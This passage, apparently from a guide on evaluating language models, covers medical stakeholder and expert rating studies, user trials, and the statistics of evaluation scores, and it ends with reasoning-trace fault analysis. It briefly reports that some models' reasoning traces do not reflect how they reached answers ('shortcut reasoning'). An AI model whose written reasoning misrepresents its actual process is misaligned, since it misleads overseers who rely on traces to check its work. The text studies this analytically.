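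Stakeholders usually can't judge correctness. A patient might find a plan clear, kind and easy to follow even though it combines clarithromycin with her simvastatin. But she may be the only person who knows that she stopped taking simvastatin last month, and some stakeholders are experts, such as doctors who would use a model's diagnoses at work. The evaluator should therefore decide what each group is competent to judge. If lay people rate accuracy at all, the report should call the result perceived accuracy.

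### Rating finished answers

The easiest design is to show people finished answers and ask for ratings. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, used it to compare lay trust with accuracy. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate (yes, maybe or no), and the team sorted the answers into high-accuracy and low-accuracy groups. They then took 30 answers from each group and 30 by doctors, and 96 members of the public each rated ten of these without knowing who had written them.

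| | Judged valid | Understood (1 to 5) | Trusted (1 to 5) | Would follow (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.58 | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.48 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.97 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The public trusted GPT-3's less accurate answers about as much as the doctors' answers. Clarity may explain much of this, because people found the doctors' answers harder to understand, and some of those answers contained typing errors and half-finished sentences. The low-accuracy group could also include answers that no physician had called wrong, since three "maybes" and a "yes" were enough to put an answer there. The study is still good evidence that lay ratings can't replace a check by experts. Few people check the advice themselves. In the survey reported in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore,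 2025), 63 people had used chatbots for health information. Thirty of them had followed the advice and only 12 had cross-checked it.

A small study of models much newer than GPT-3 points the same way. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, collected answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 medical questions from the online forum Reddit. Five physicians rated qualities such as accuracy, completeness and potential harm. They saw clear differences between the models and put ChatGPT first on most measures, though a length limit that applied only to Claude may have lowered its completeness ratings. Ten lay people rated how understandable, trustworthy and easy to act on the answers were, and scored all three models about equally. The two groups rated different qualities, so the answers may have been equally clear despite the differences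 the physicians saw. The lay raters were students and graduates with an average age of about 25, so their ratings are weak evidence of whether an 81-year-old could follow a plan for nine medicines.

In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 37 physicians to judge models that might assist them, and compared their judgments with benchmark scores. For each of nine cases, six models and three physicians (a senior specialist, a junior specialist and a doctor from another field) questioned a simulated patient, made a diagnosis and proposed treatment. The 37 physicians each judged at least three cases, ranking the nine analyses of a case and scoring them from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 came first, just ahead of the senior specialists.

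Xu and colleagues then combined the seven scores into one figure for perceived capability, weighting each dimension by how well it predicted the rankings. They compared this figure with how often each model's first diagnosis was right on DiagnosisArena, a benchmark of real cases. Models with higher benchmark scores generally had higher perceived capability, but the gains seemed to shrink towards the top. A smoothed curve fitted the results with an *R*² of 0.97, but a flexible curve will usually fit six points well, so the flattening is only a possibility.

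To find out which dimensions have little weight in the benchmark, the team shuffled the models' scores on one dimension 10,000 times and counted how often the new ranking came close to the benchmark's. A high count suggests that the dimension has little weight. The table also shows estimates, from a separate regression, of how strongly each dimension influenced the physicians' rankings when the others stayed the same.

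| Dimension | Influence on physicians' rankings | Shuffles that came close to the benchmark's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical acceptability | 0.58 | 8,065 |
| Logic of the questioning | 0.44 | 7,143 |
| Accuracy of the diagnosis | 0.36 | 147 |
| Soundness of the reasoning | 0.33 | 121 |
| Completeness of the treatment | 0.26 | 3,858 |
| Completeness of the diagnosis | 0.23 | 149 |
| Appropriateness of the treatment | 0.18 | 530 |

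The high counts for questioning and for completeness of treatment are unsurprising, because a score for the first diagnosis measures neither. The physicians' own priorities are more informative. Clinical acceptability was an overall judgement, so it was bound to follow the overall ranking closely, but the physicians also gave the logic of the questioning about as much weight as a correct diagnosis. In their comments, they identified dangers that a diagnosis score wouldn't reflect. One objected to a model's plan to give large volumes of fluid to a patient whose kidneys had failed after heart failure, because the heart couldn't have coped.

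The physicians could see reference answers, so the study doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong diagnosis without them. To find out, a hospital would have to withhold the reference answers and include some diagnoses it knows to be wrong.

### Using the model on a task

Ratings don't show whether an answer helps anyone. To measure that, the evaluator has to let people use the model and check what they decide or do. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, in which 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios written by doctors. The participants had to say what the condition might be and what to do about it, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. Some had a language model to help them. The control group used any other method they liked, mostly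 a search engine.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ identified the right condition in 94.9 per cent of cases when researchers gave them the medical scenarios directly, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. People using search tools identified it in over 40 per cent of cases, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The same article reports that the models alone chose the right course of action in over 56 per cent of cases, and people using them did so in about 44 per cent.

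The comparison with the control group shows that the models didn't help people decide better, and the comparison with the models alone shows that a lack of medical knowledge was not the main obstacle. Bean and colleagues found that users often didn't know what information to give, that small changes in wording produced very different replies, and that users struggled to separate good advice from bad when a reply contained both. In one example, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. One wrote of suddenly having the worst headache ever, and the model correctly told them to seek help immediately. The other wrote of a terrible headache, and the model suggested that it might be a migraine and advised rest in a dark room, a reply that might have earned good marks for clarity and tone.

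The participants imagined being ill, and people who are really ill might describe their symptoms more fully or less coherently. The study took place in late 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. The 34.5 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate for any current model, but the design is still right for the question.

A cheaper alternative is to script the user's side of the conversation, though this can't show what people do with the reply. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* uses four scripted cases written by physicians. Each opens with a vague, misspelled and harmless-sounding message and reveals the danger gradually, so an evaluator can check whether the model asks the important questions first. Doctors rely heavily on such questions. The paper cites a study of 80 new patients in which the referral letter and the patient's account were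 enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

The hospital could run a small, simple trial that randomly gives patients or their relatives either a model's plan or the usual discharge letter, then asks each of them to fill a weekly pill box with dummy pills. A pharmacist would count the mistakes. The specialists should remove any unsafe plan before the trial begins.

Evaluators can also study staff at their normal work. In *Using LLM-Generated Draft Replies to Support Human Experts*, Bach, Babic and colleagues (2024) examined a help desk at DNV, a company that certifies ships, where ChatGPT-3.5 drafted replies to technical questions. They surveyed and interviewed the staff, who were "skeptical but curious", and found a moderate similarity between the drafts and the replies staff sent. Similarity is easy to calculate and reflects what people did, but it is an ambiguous sign of whether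 a draft helped. A draft can help someone who then rewrites it completely, and a hurried employee may send a wrong draft unchanged. Staff also chose when to ask for a draft, so the results may not apply to the questions for which they didn't want one.

### Helping to write the questions and rubric

Stakeholders can also help design a test's questions and rubric. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues asked 101 community health workers in four districts of Rwanda to record questions about the kinds of patients they see. These workers have limited medical training and are often a patient's first contact with the health system. They submitted 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda, of which local nurses accepted 5,609. Malaria and the care of mothers and newborns were the most common named topics. Local stakeholders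 also helped adapt the rubric, so it covers understanding of the local context and demographic bias.

Five models answered the questions, as did local general practitioners and nurses. Six senior doctors then graded the answers to a random sample of the questions, scoring each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 measures. The team dropped 18 questions on which the graders couldn't resolve their disagreements, leaving 506. Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.49 and GPT-4o 4.48, and Gemini beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points. The four models that could work in Kinyarwanda scored about 0.15 points lower than in English but still beat the clinicians.

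The health workers wrote the questions but didn't grade the answers. Rutunda and colleagues think the graders favoured the models' long, structured answers over the clinicians' brief ones. The general practitioners averaged 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but only 3.38 for including everything important. Health workers might prefer the shorter answers, for example when treating a feverish child.

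The questions were also more complete than the ones a deployed system would receive. The team had trained the workers to include all the relevant details, and the nurses rejected more than a fifth of the recordings, some because they lacked information a clinician would need. Missing information was one of the main problems in Bean and colleagues' trial, so the models would probably have done worse on unfiltered questions. Rutunda and colleagues acknowledge that single questions and answers don't reflect daily practice, and say that field studies are under way. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* describes the protocol for one of them.

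Hamna and colleagues gave community members a larger role. Five Indian health organisations, which could spare only a few hours each, suggested topics and criteria. Fifteen native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam wrote 810 questions. Twenty-three native speakers, including 12 who had worked on the questions, graded three models' answers. They marked each answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for clarity, helpfulness, completeness and accuracy, and recorded a voice note explaining each mark.

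The team described accuracy as a "general perception" and wrote no reference answers, partly because many of the questions have no single right answer. But some do, such as one person's question about whether eating papaya leaves helps against dengue fever, and a grader who believes it does may give a wrong answer full marks. The hospital can avoid this by having nurses and patients help write the questions and criteria, then asking patients to grade clarity and practicality and specialists to grade correctness. If the hospital uses a model to draft the rubric, a few patients should check the draft. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) recommends a similar check by community members for tests of image generators.

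### Reporting the grades side by side

Experts and stakeholders sometimes agree. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both therapists and members of the public tended to rate models' answers favourably, although the study had only 23 responses from therapists. When the groups disagree, an average can hide the disagreement. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), experts gave physicians' answers to one set of medical questions 5.00 on all three of their measures, while patients gave the same answers 2.50, 2.10 and 2.30. The average of the six figures is 3.65, which makes the answers look middling, though neither group judged them so. The experts may have treated the physicians' answers as the standard, since their scores didn't vary. Even so, anyone who wants to improve the answers needs to know that patients disliked them.

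Evaluators should report each group's grades separately, along with the group's size, how the team recruited its members, the exact questions they answered and whether they saw a reference answer. Nurses' and patients' grades should also be in separate columns, because a plan can suit one group and not the other.

Separate averages don't show whether the two groups liked the same answers. Afolabi and colleagues matched the grades answer by answer and found that lay people tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete. Lay people tended to trust Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them more accurate. These patterns are tentative because each rests on 30 answers. Comparing five physician measures with three lay measures also gives 15 correlations per model, some of which will look notable by chance.

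If each group answers a yes-or-no question about every plan, the hospital can count the plans that get each pair of answers. Suppose the specialists judge 11 of the 15 plans safe, and patients say they would follow 12. Given only those totals, patients might follow anywhere from one to four of the unsafe plans. A table that matches the two groups' grades plan by plan gives the actual number.

| | Patients would follow it | Patients would not follow it |
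|---|---|---|
| Specialists judge it safe | 9 | 2 |
| Specialists judge it unsafe | 3 | 1 |

The three unsafe plans that patients would follow are the most serious problem, and patients' approval makes them more dangerous. The hospital should find out what the model got wrong in them. The two safe plans that patients would reject need a different fix, such as plainer wording or fewer daily doses, and the patients' comments are the best guide to which change to make.

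## How much a score can prove with ten cases or thousands of questions

The hospital's specialists judged 11 of 15 plans safe, or 73 per cent. With five different patients, the count might have been 8 or 14. To measure this uncertainty, statisticians treat the cases as a random draw from a much larger set of similar ones and calculate how much the score would vary from draw to draw. Much recent work on language models builds on formulas from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Few developers draw their questions at random, so the margins of error in this section are usually too small for claims about questions in general.

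### The margin of error of a score

Suppose a model has probability *p* of getting a randomly drawn question right. Its mark is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and the average mark is *p*. The variance of a mark, which is its average squared distance from *p*, is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

The variances of independent marks add up, so the total of *n* marks has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the total by *n* to get the score divides the variance by *n*². The square root of the result is the standard error:

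SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, the standard error of its score is √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000) ≈ 0.0145. About 95 per cent of large samples of questions give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, so the evaluator can report 70 per cent, plus or minus 2.8 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many questions.

### Why small sets need a different formula

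For 7 right answers out of 10, the same formula gives an interval from 42 to 98 per cent. For 9 out of 10, the upper limit is 109 per cent, which is impossible. For 10 out of 10, the margin is zero, which would mean that the model never fails. The formula estimates the variance from the score, and that estimate is unreliable when there are few answers. The formula also relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent marks follow a bell curve.

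Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, simulated 80,000 sets of 3 to 100 results for which they knew the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every value of *p* that would make the observed score *s* unsurprising:

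(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 7 out of 10, the Wilson interval runs from 40 to 89 per cent. The Bayesian alternative, which treats every accuracy as equally likely at first, gives 39 to 89 per cent. For 10 out of 10, the Wilson interval is 72 to 100 per cent. The hospital should also use the Wilson interval for each cell of its grid, where 20 right answers out of 25 give a range of 61 to 91 per cent.

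Ten cases can't establish a success rate very precisely, but they can refute a strong claim. If a company's model really succeeds 95 per cent of the time, as the company says, it has only about a 1 per cent chance of failing three or more cases out of ten.

A set with no failures needs its own calculation. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *f* gives the highest failure rate consistent with the results at 95 per cent confidence.

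| Cases, all successful | Highest failure rate still allowed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If a model writes safe plans for all five of the hospital's patients, its plans could still be unsafe nearly half the time.

These calculations reduce each case to a pass or a fail, but an expert who reads the whole answer learns much more. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that people learn a lot from a few hard interview problems because they look at how a candidate solved them, whereas most model tests return only right or wrong after a great deal of work. Wang expects that smaller and harder tests will need to produce more information per question. However, reading the answers closely doesn't make a small set of cases more representative of the wider patient population.

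### Answers that are not independent

Suppose the hospital has 300 questions and asks each one in four different wordings, which gives 1,200 answers. A model that knows an interaction will usually get all four wordings right, so the answers aren't independent. If each question has *m* wordings and the marks within a question have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the score is larger than the simple formula gives by a factor of

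1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With *m* = 4 and *ρ* = 0.8, the factor is 3.4, so the 1,200 answers are equivalent to 1,200/3.4 ≈ 353 independent ones. At a score of 70 per cent, the margin is 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 if all 1,200 answers were independent.

Miller gives a more general formula, which works for groups, or clusters, of any size:

SE² = (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

Here *s̄* is the average mark, and the sum runs over every pair of answers *i* and *j* in the same cluster, including each answer paired with itself. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62. It hardly changed on RACE-H, another reading test. The layout of a test alone doesn't determine the size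 of the correction, so the evaluator has to calculate it from the results.

The clustered formula also fails when there are few clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters gave intervals of the right width, but it had an advantage because the data were simulated from the same model it assumed. The hospital's 15 plans are also clustered, since three models wrote plans for each patient. If one patient is hard to treat, all three plans for that patient may be unsafe.

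### Running the same questions again

A score varies both because another set of questions might be harder and because a model may answer the same question differently the next time. Miller separates the two:

variance of the score = (*Q* + *R*/*K*)/*n*

*Q* is the variance of the model's chance of success across questions, *R* is the average variance of its marks on a single question, and *K* is the number of runs. Repeating the test reduces only the part of the score's variance that comes from *R*. If a model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then *Q* = 1/12 and *R* = 1/6. Four runs then give half the variance of one run, and no number of runs can remove more than two thirds of it.

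The two ways of scoring 80 per cent on the hospital's grid are the extremes. If a model always gets the same 480 questions right, *R* is zero and repeating the test adds nothing. If it has a four-in-five chance of getting each question right, *Q* is zero and running the test ten times is as good as asking ten times as many questions. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, to get steadier results, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase *Q*.

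For a claim about only the questions in the test, the only variation that matters is between runs. Wang gives the example of famous open problems, which nobody treats as a sample of something else. Most claims go beyond the test questions, so error bars based only on reruns are too narrow for them. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computer tasks for agents, has error bars of this kind, and they separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) reanalysed 22,198 runs and added the variation between tasks and between harnesses, after which the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Including the variation between harnesses is right for a claim about a model in general, but it makes the intervals too wide for someone who will use the model in the same harness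 as the leaderboard.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose model A gets 480 of the hospital's 600 questions right and model B gets 456, a difference of four percentage points. Because both models answered the same questions, the evaluator can compare them question by question. If they had answered different questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 2.4 points. The margin of error would then be 4.7 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

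| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 432 | 48 |
| A wrong | 24 | 96 |

The 528 questions on which the models did equally well have a difference of zero. Only the other 72 help to decide which model is better. If *b* and *c* are the numbers of questions that only A and only B got right, the standard error of the difference is

√((*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)²) / √*n*

which is 1.4 points here. The difference is 4 points, plus or minus 2.8, so A is probably better. Pairing costs nothing, and it reduces the error whenever models tend to find the same questions hard.

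Wang used large collections of real results to measure the gains from pairing and repeated runs. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two models that each score about 50 per cent need to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant (p below 0.05). Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. These figures come only from tests with right and wrong answers, and they depend on the sampling temperature.

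An evaluator can use the same quantities to decide how many questions to write. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the usual 5 per cent level, the test needs

*n* = 7.85*V*/*d*²

questions, where *V* is the variance of the difference on one question. For a three-point difference, Miller calculates 969 questions and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. The example uses *V* = 1/9, but its stated assumptions give 1/12, so about 730 would be enough. Those assumptions also leave out variation between runs. With one right-or-wrong answer per question and chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 1, *V* rises to 5/12 and the test needs about 3,600 questions. Ten answers per question would bring it back to about 1,000. For the hospital, running a question ten times is much cheaper than asking a pharmacologist to write three more.

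Case studies rarely contain enough comparisons for such a test. If two models are equally good, the chance that one of them does better on all five patients is 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625, so even that result would not be significant at the 5 per cent level. The same calculation gives 0.5 for GPT-6 Astra's lead of two conjectures to none in FrontierMath Erdős.

A table of nine models contains 36 pairs. If all nine were equally good, testing each pair at the 5 per cent level would produce almost two false differences on average. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper about free software for these tests, corrects for the number of comparisons in a table of nine models' MMLU scores. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models are no longer significant, even with 14,042 questions. The tests were unpaired because only the total scores were public, and paired tests might find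 some of those three gaps significant.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired and clustered analysis to any number of language models by fitting one statistical model to all the results. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, recommends a similar approach that also estimates how hard each question is.

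### Why more questions do not remove a bias

A bias is an error that pushes every result the same way, as when a scoring program gives credit for incomplete answers. The average squared error of a score is

bias² + variance

and only the variance falls as the number of questions grows. This table gives the typical error, the square root of that sum, for a model whose true accuracy is about 50 per cent.

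| Questions | Typical error, no bias | Typical error, 10-point bias |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.0 points | 14.1 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 11.2 points |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 10.1 points |

A score from 2,000 questions with a 10-point bias is about as far from the truth as a score from 25 unbiased cases. It is also more misleading, because the evaluator would report a margin of error of only 2.2 points. Messing demonstrates this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. When one model judge with one prompt scored 100 matches, its 95 per cent intervals were reasonably reliable. With 2,000 matches, they contained the average of all 15 combinations of judge and prompt only 78 per cent of the time, because the extra data narrowed the intervals but left them centred on one judge's scores.

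A bias cancels in a comparison if it affects both models equally. Wrong answer keys often have nearly equal effects. If 10 per cent of the keys are wrong and no model matches them, models with true accuracies of 90 and 80 per cent score 81 and 72. Both scores are far too low, but the ranking is right and the gap shrinks only from ten points to nine. The same is true of one model tested before and after a change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a model judge's biases cancel in such a test if they stay the same, unless the judge can't detect any part of the change. However, retraining can also change a model's style, and a judge biased towards long answers would score longer ones higher even if they were no better. Kaplan also compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, which should give a difference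 of zero. This is a good way to measure noise, but it can't reveal a judge's bias, because the bias cancels there too.

The bias doesn't cancel out of a comparison when it differs between models. A strict answer format lowers scores more for models that often break it, and a judge may favour answers written in its own style. Selective reporting has the same effect. According to Messing, Meta tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result. Choosing the best of 27 equally good versions would have raised the rating by about 56 Elo points through luck alone if one model judge with one prompt had scored Messing's sample of matches. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would have reduced the increase to 32 points.

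### Variation between graders

A grader can distort a comparison by being strict with one model in particular, for example because its plans follow another country's habits. If *g* graders each mark every model on the same *n* cases, the error variance of a model's score relative to the others is

*A*/*n* + *B*/*g* + *C*/(*ng*)

where *A* measures how far models suit some cases better than others, *B* how far graders favour particular models, and *C* everything else. More cases don't reduce *B*/*g*. Suppose that a specialist's leaning for or against a model is typically 0.3 points on a five-point scale. With two specialists, the margin for the difference between two models is then at least 1.96 × √(2 × 0.3²/2) ≈ 0.6 points, even if they grade a thousand plans. Eight specialists would halve it.

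*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) estimated these quantities for model judges from 350,000 judgments of 42 systems. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the systems, and 0.8 is a conventional minimum. With one grader and unlimited questions, it can't exceed *S*/(*S* + *B*), where *S* is the variance of the true differences. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, this limit was 0.798, estimated from six current judges marking from 0 to 5. One judge could therefore never reach 0.8, but five judges could with 30 questions. The limits for two other question sets were higher, at 0.83 and 0.92.

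When the judges chose between two answers instead of giving marks, the limit rose to 0.986 and so almost disappeared, though this figure comes from only 11 systems. Anand also found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. This advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one of them, so it doesn't cancel unless every pair appears in both orders.

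Graders' overall strictness also matters when the claim is about a rate. Messing had three model judges decide whether 141 answers to dangerous requests were safe. Differences in the judges' strictness accounted for 44 per cent of the uncertainty in the average, and disagreements about particular answers for another 17 per cent. A hospital that wants to report how often a model's plans are safe therefore needs several graders, even if it tests only one model. It may also be able to correct a model judge's bias with a sample of expert grades.

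### Item response models

A percentage counts an easy question and a hard one equally. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school tests, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that model *m* gets item *i* right is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*ᵢ(*θ*ₘ − *b*ᵢ)))

where *θ*ₘ is the model's ability, *b*ᵢ the item's difficulty and *a*ᵢ its discrimination, meaning how sharply success depends on ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half.

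This also makes saturation measurable. The information a question gives about a model's ability is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), where *a* is the question's discrimination and *P* is the model's chance of answering correctly. It is largest when *P* is one half. A grid of questions that a model gets right 98 per cent of the time needs about 13 times as many questions to match the precision of a grid that it gets right half the time. A question with negative discrimination, which weaker models get right more often than stronger ones, may have the wrong answer in the key. But these estimates need results from many models, and Wang warns that variation between runs can make the estimates for individual questions unreliable.

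### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the same formula to whole benchmarks instead of single items. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) to combine scores from 41 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmarks in common can be compared on the same scale if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The index can also track progress for longer than any single benchmark, because it can rely on harder benchmarks as easier ones saturate.

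Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150. Each benchmark has a difficulty on this scale and a slope, which serves as its discrimination. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model needs about 35 more points on the scale to go from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Every other model gets a 90 per cent interval for its position relative to the two fixed models. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent.

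The units of Epoch AI's index are hard to interpret. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where the size of each step depends on the statistical model's assumptions. A rise from 130 to 140 needn't be the same gain in ability as one from 140 to 150. The evaluation group METR instead expresses ability as a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that time horizons are easier to interpret, but that Epoch AI can combine many more benchmarks because it doesn't tie its scale to an outside quantity.

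A single number also hides a model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Two models with the same index could differ greatly on blood thinners, which is what the hospital needs to know about. The choice of benchmarks also affects the result, as the weighting of cells does in a grid. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab found this when it added human scores to the Rosetta Stone data. With every benchmark included, average people came out as more capable than experts in their own fields. Most of the average people's scores came from common-sense tests that models used to do poorly on, so the method rated those tests as difficult and gave people who passed them high ability estimates. The experts had mostly taken hard science tests. Removing 8 of the 38 benchmarks restored the expected order. The Lab blames missing data for at least part of the problem, but it also accepts that one scale can't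 fully describe both people and models.

### Testing whether scores measure one ability or several

Researchers can test statistically whether a single number is enough, which is a question of construct validity. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined Artificial Analysis results on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or tasks with tools. The main analysis used the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12. Zhu first used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. By the rule Zhu had chosen in advance, one factor was enough, so the four work benchmarks didn't appear to measure a separate ability.

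For the second test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. Three factors predicted the hidden scores better than one, both for the work benchmarks and for the other eight. For the work benchmarks, the improvement equalled about 4 per cent of the variance in their scores, with an interval from 2 to 6 per cent. Three factors did better with the linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but one factor did better with two other methods. Some of the 96 configurations are the same model at different effort settings, so the results are clustered and the real uncertainty may be larger. One index probably captures most of what these benchmarks have in common but loses a little useful information.

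Even a strong common factor doesn't prove that there is one general ability. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. In Zhu's data, a model's release date explained half of the variation in the main factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* similarly found that the dominant factor on an older leaderboard of open models seemed to mainly reflect the models' size. A statistical model that separated size from ability predicted scores on unseen tests better than one that didn't.

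Such tests require results from dozens of models, so the hospital can't run them on its own data. If it ranks three models by their grid scores and again by the specialists' grades, the two rankings will match by luck one time in six.

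## Finding out where and why the reasoning fails

If a model does badly on the hospital's questions about blood thinners, the hospital needs to know what goes wrong before it can warn its doctors about a particular mistake or ask the developer to fix it. Specialists can read the model's answers and identify the faults, or the evaluation team can compare scores on questions that differ in a known way. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, defines reasoning behaviour as the flow of logic that leads to a conclusion, and criticises how few medical studies examine it.

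### Labelling faults

The pharmacologists first read roughly 30 answers, with the reasoning traces if the developer provides them, and write a short note at each answer's first wrong step. They record that error separately from its consequences, because one misread kidney test can make nine doses wrong. They then group similar notes and give each group a label, a definition and an example. A second specialist, who hasn't seen the notes, applies the labels to new answers. If the two specialists often disagree about a label, its definition is probably too vague. A label that rarely fits the new answers probably describes an error peculiar to the first batch.

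Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, sort the criteria used in earlier research under four headings, which make a useful starting list:

- groundedness, whether a step matches the information given (a plan fails if it puts the patient's weight at 84 kilograms when her record has 48)
- validity, whether the step follows from earlier ones without error (a plan fails if it notes her failing kidneys and concludes that the usual dose is safe)
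- coherence, whether earlier steps supply what this one needs (a plan fails if it adjusts a dose using a figure it never explained)
- utility, whether the step helps to reach the right answer.

Specialists can easily see patterns in a handful of cases that are due to chance. Suppose they check five plans for 20 kinds of fault, and each fault has a one-in-five chance of appearing in any plan, independently of the others. The chance that a particular fault appears in at least three of the five plans is only about 6 per cent, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 70 per cent. The specialists would then probably report a recurring weakness even though all the faults were equally common.

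A reasoning trace also may not show how the model reached its answer. Lee and Hockenmaier use the term "shortcut reasoning" for cases where a model writes invalid steps but guesses the right answer directly from the question. They cite a finding that 51.8 per cent of correct answers to the olympiad-level problems in Omni-MATH came with an invalid trace. An error in the trace of a wrong answer may therefore not be the reason the answer is wrong. Some services show only a summary of the trace, so a reader can't tell whether a step missing from the summary was also missing from the trace.

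An evaluator who can edit the trace can correct a suspicious step, let the model continue from there and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays wrong, that step was probably not the cause, or not the only one. If the model's provider doesn't allow such edits, the evaluator has to change the question instead.

### Epoch AI's study of Grok 4

Experts were already diagnosing models this way in early 2025. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), they marked models' proofs on the USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release and used the reasoning traces to identify common failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25 per cent, and every other model scored less than 5 per cent.

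Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, from the summer of 2025, was broader in scope. It combined benchmark scores, problems from a personal blog, and the impressions of two mathematicians who had used the model, Greta Panova and Bartosz Naskręcki. xAI, the company behind Grok 4, paid for the study, and Epoch AI kept editorial control.

On three sets of school competition problems, Grok 4 had a combined score of 88 per cent, against 85 for the previous best models. On the much harder FrontierMath, it scored 14 and 12 per cent in two runs. These scores put Grok 4 at or near the top, but the author had to read its solutions to find out how it solved the problems.

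One problem rotates the parabola *y* = *x*² − 4 by 60° around the origin and asks where the old and new curves cross in the lower right quarter of the plane. Grok 4 and the other leading models worked out the equation of the rotated curve, substituted the original into it, and solved

3*x*⁴ + 2√3*x*³ − 25*x*² − 6√3*x* + 40 = 0

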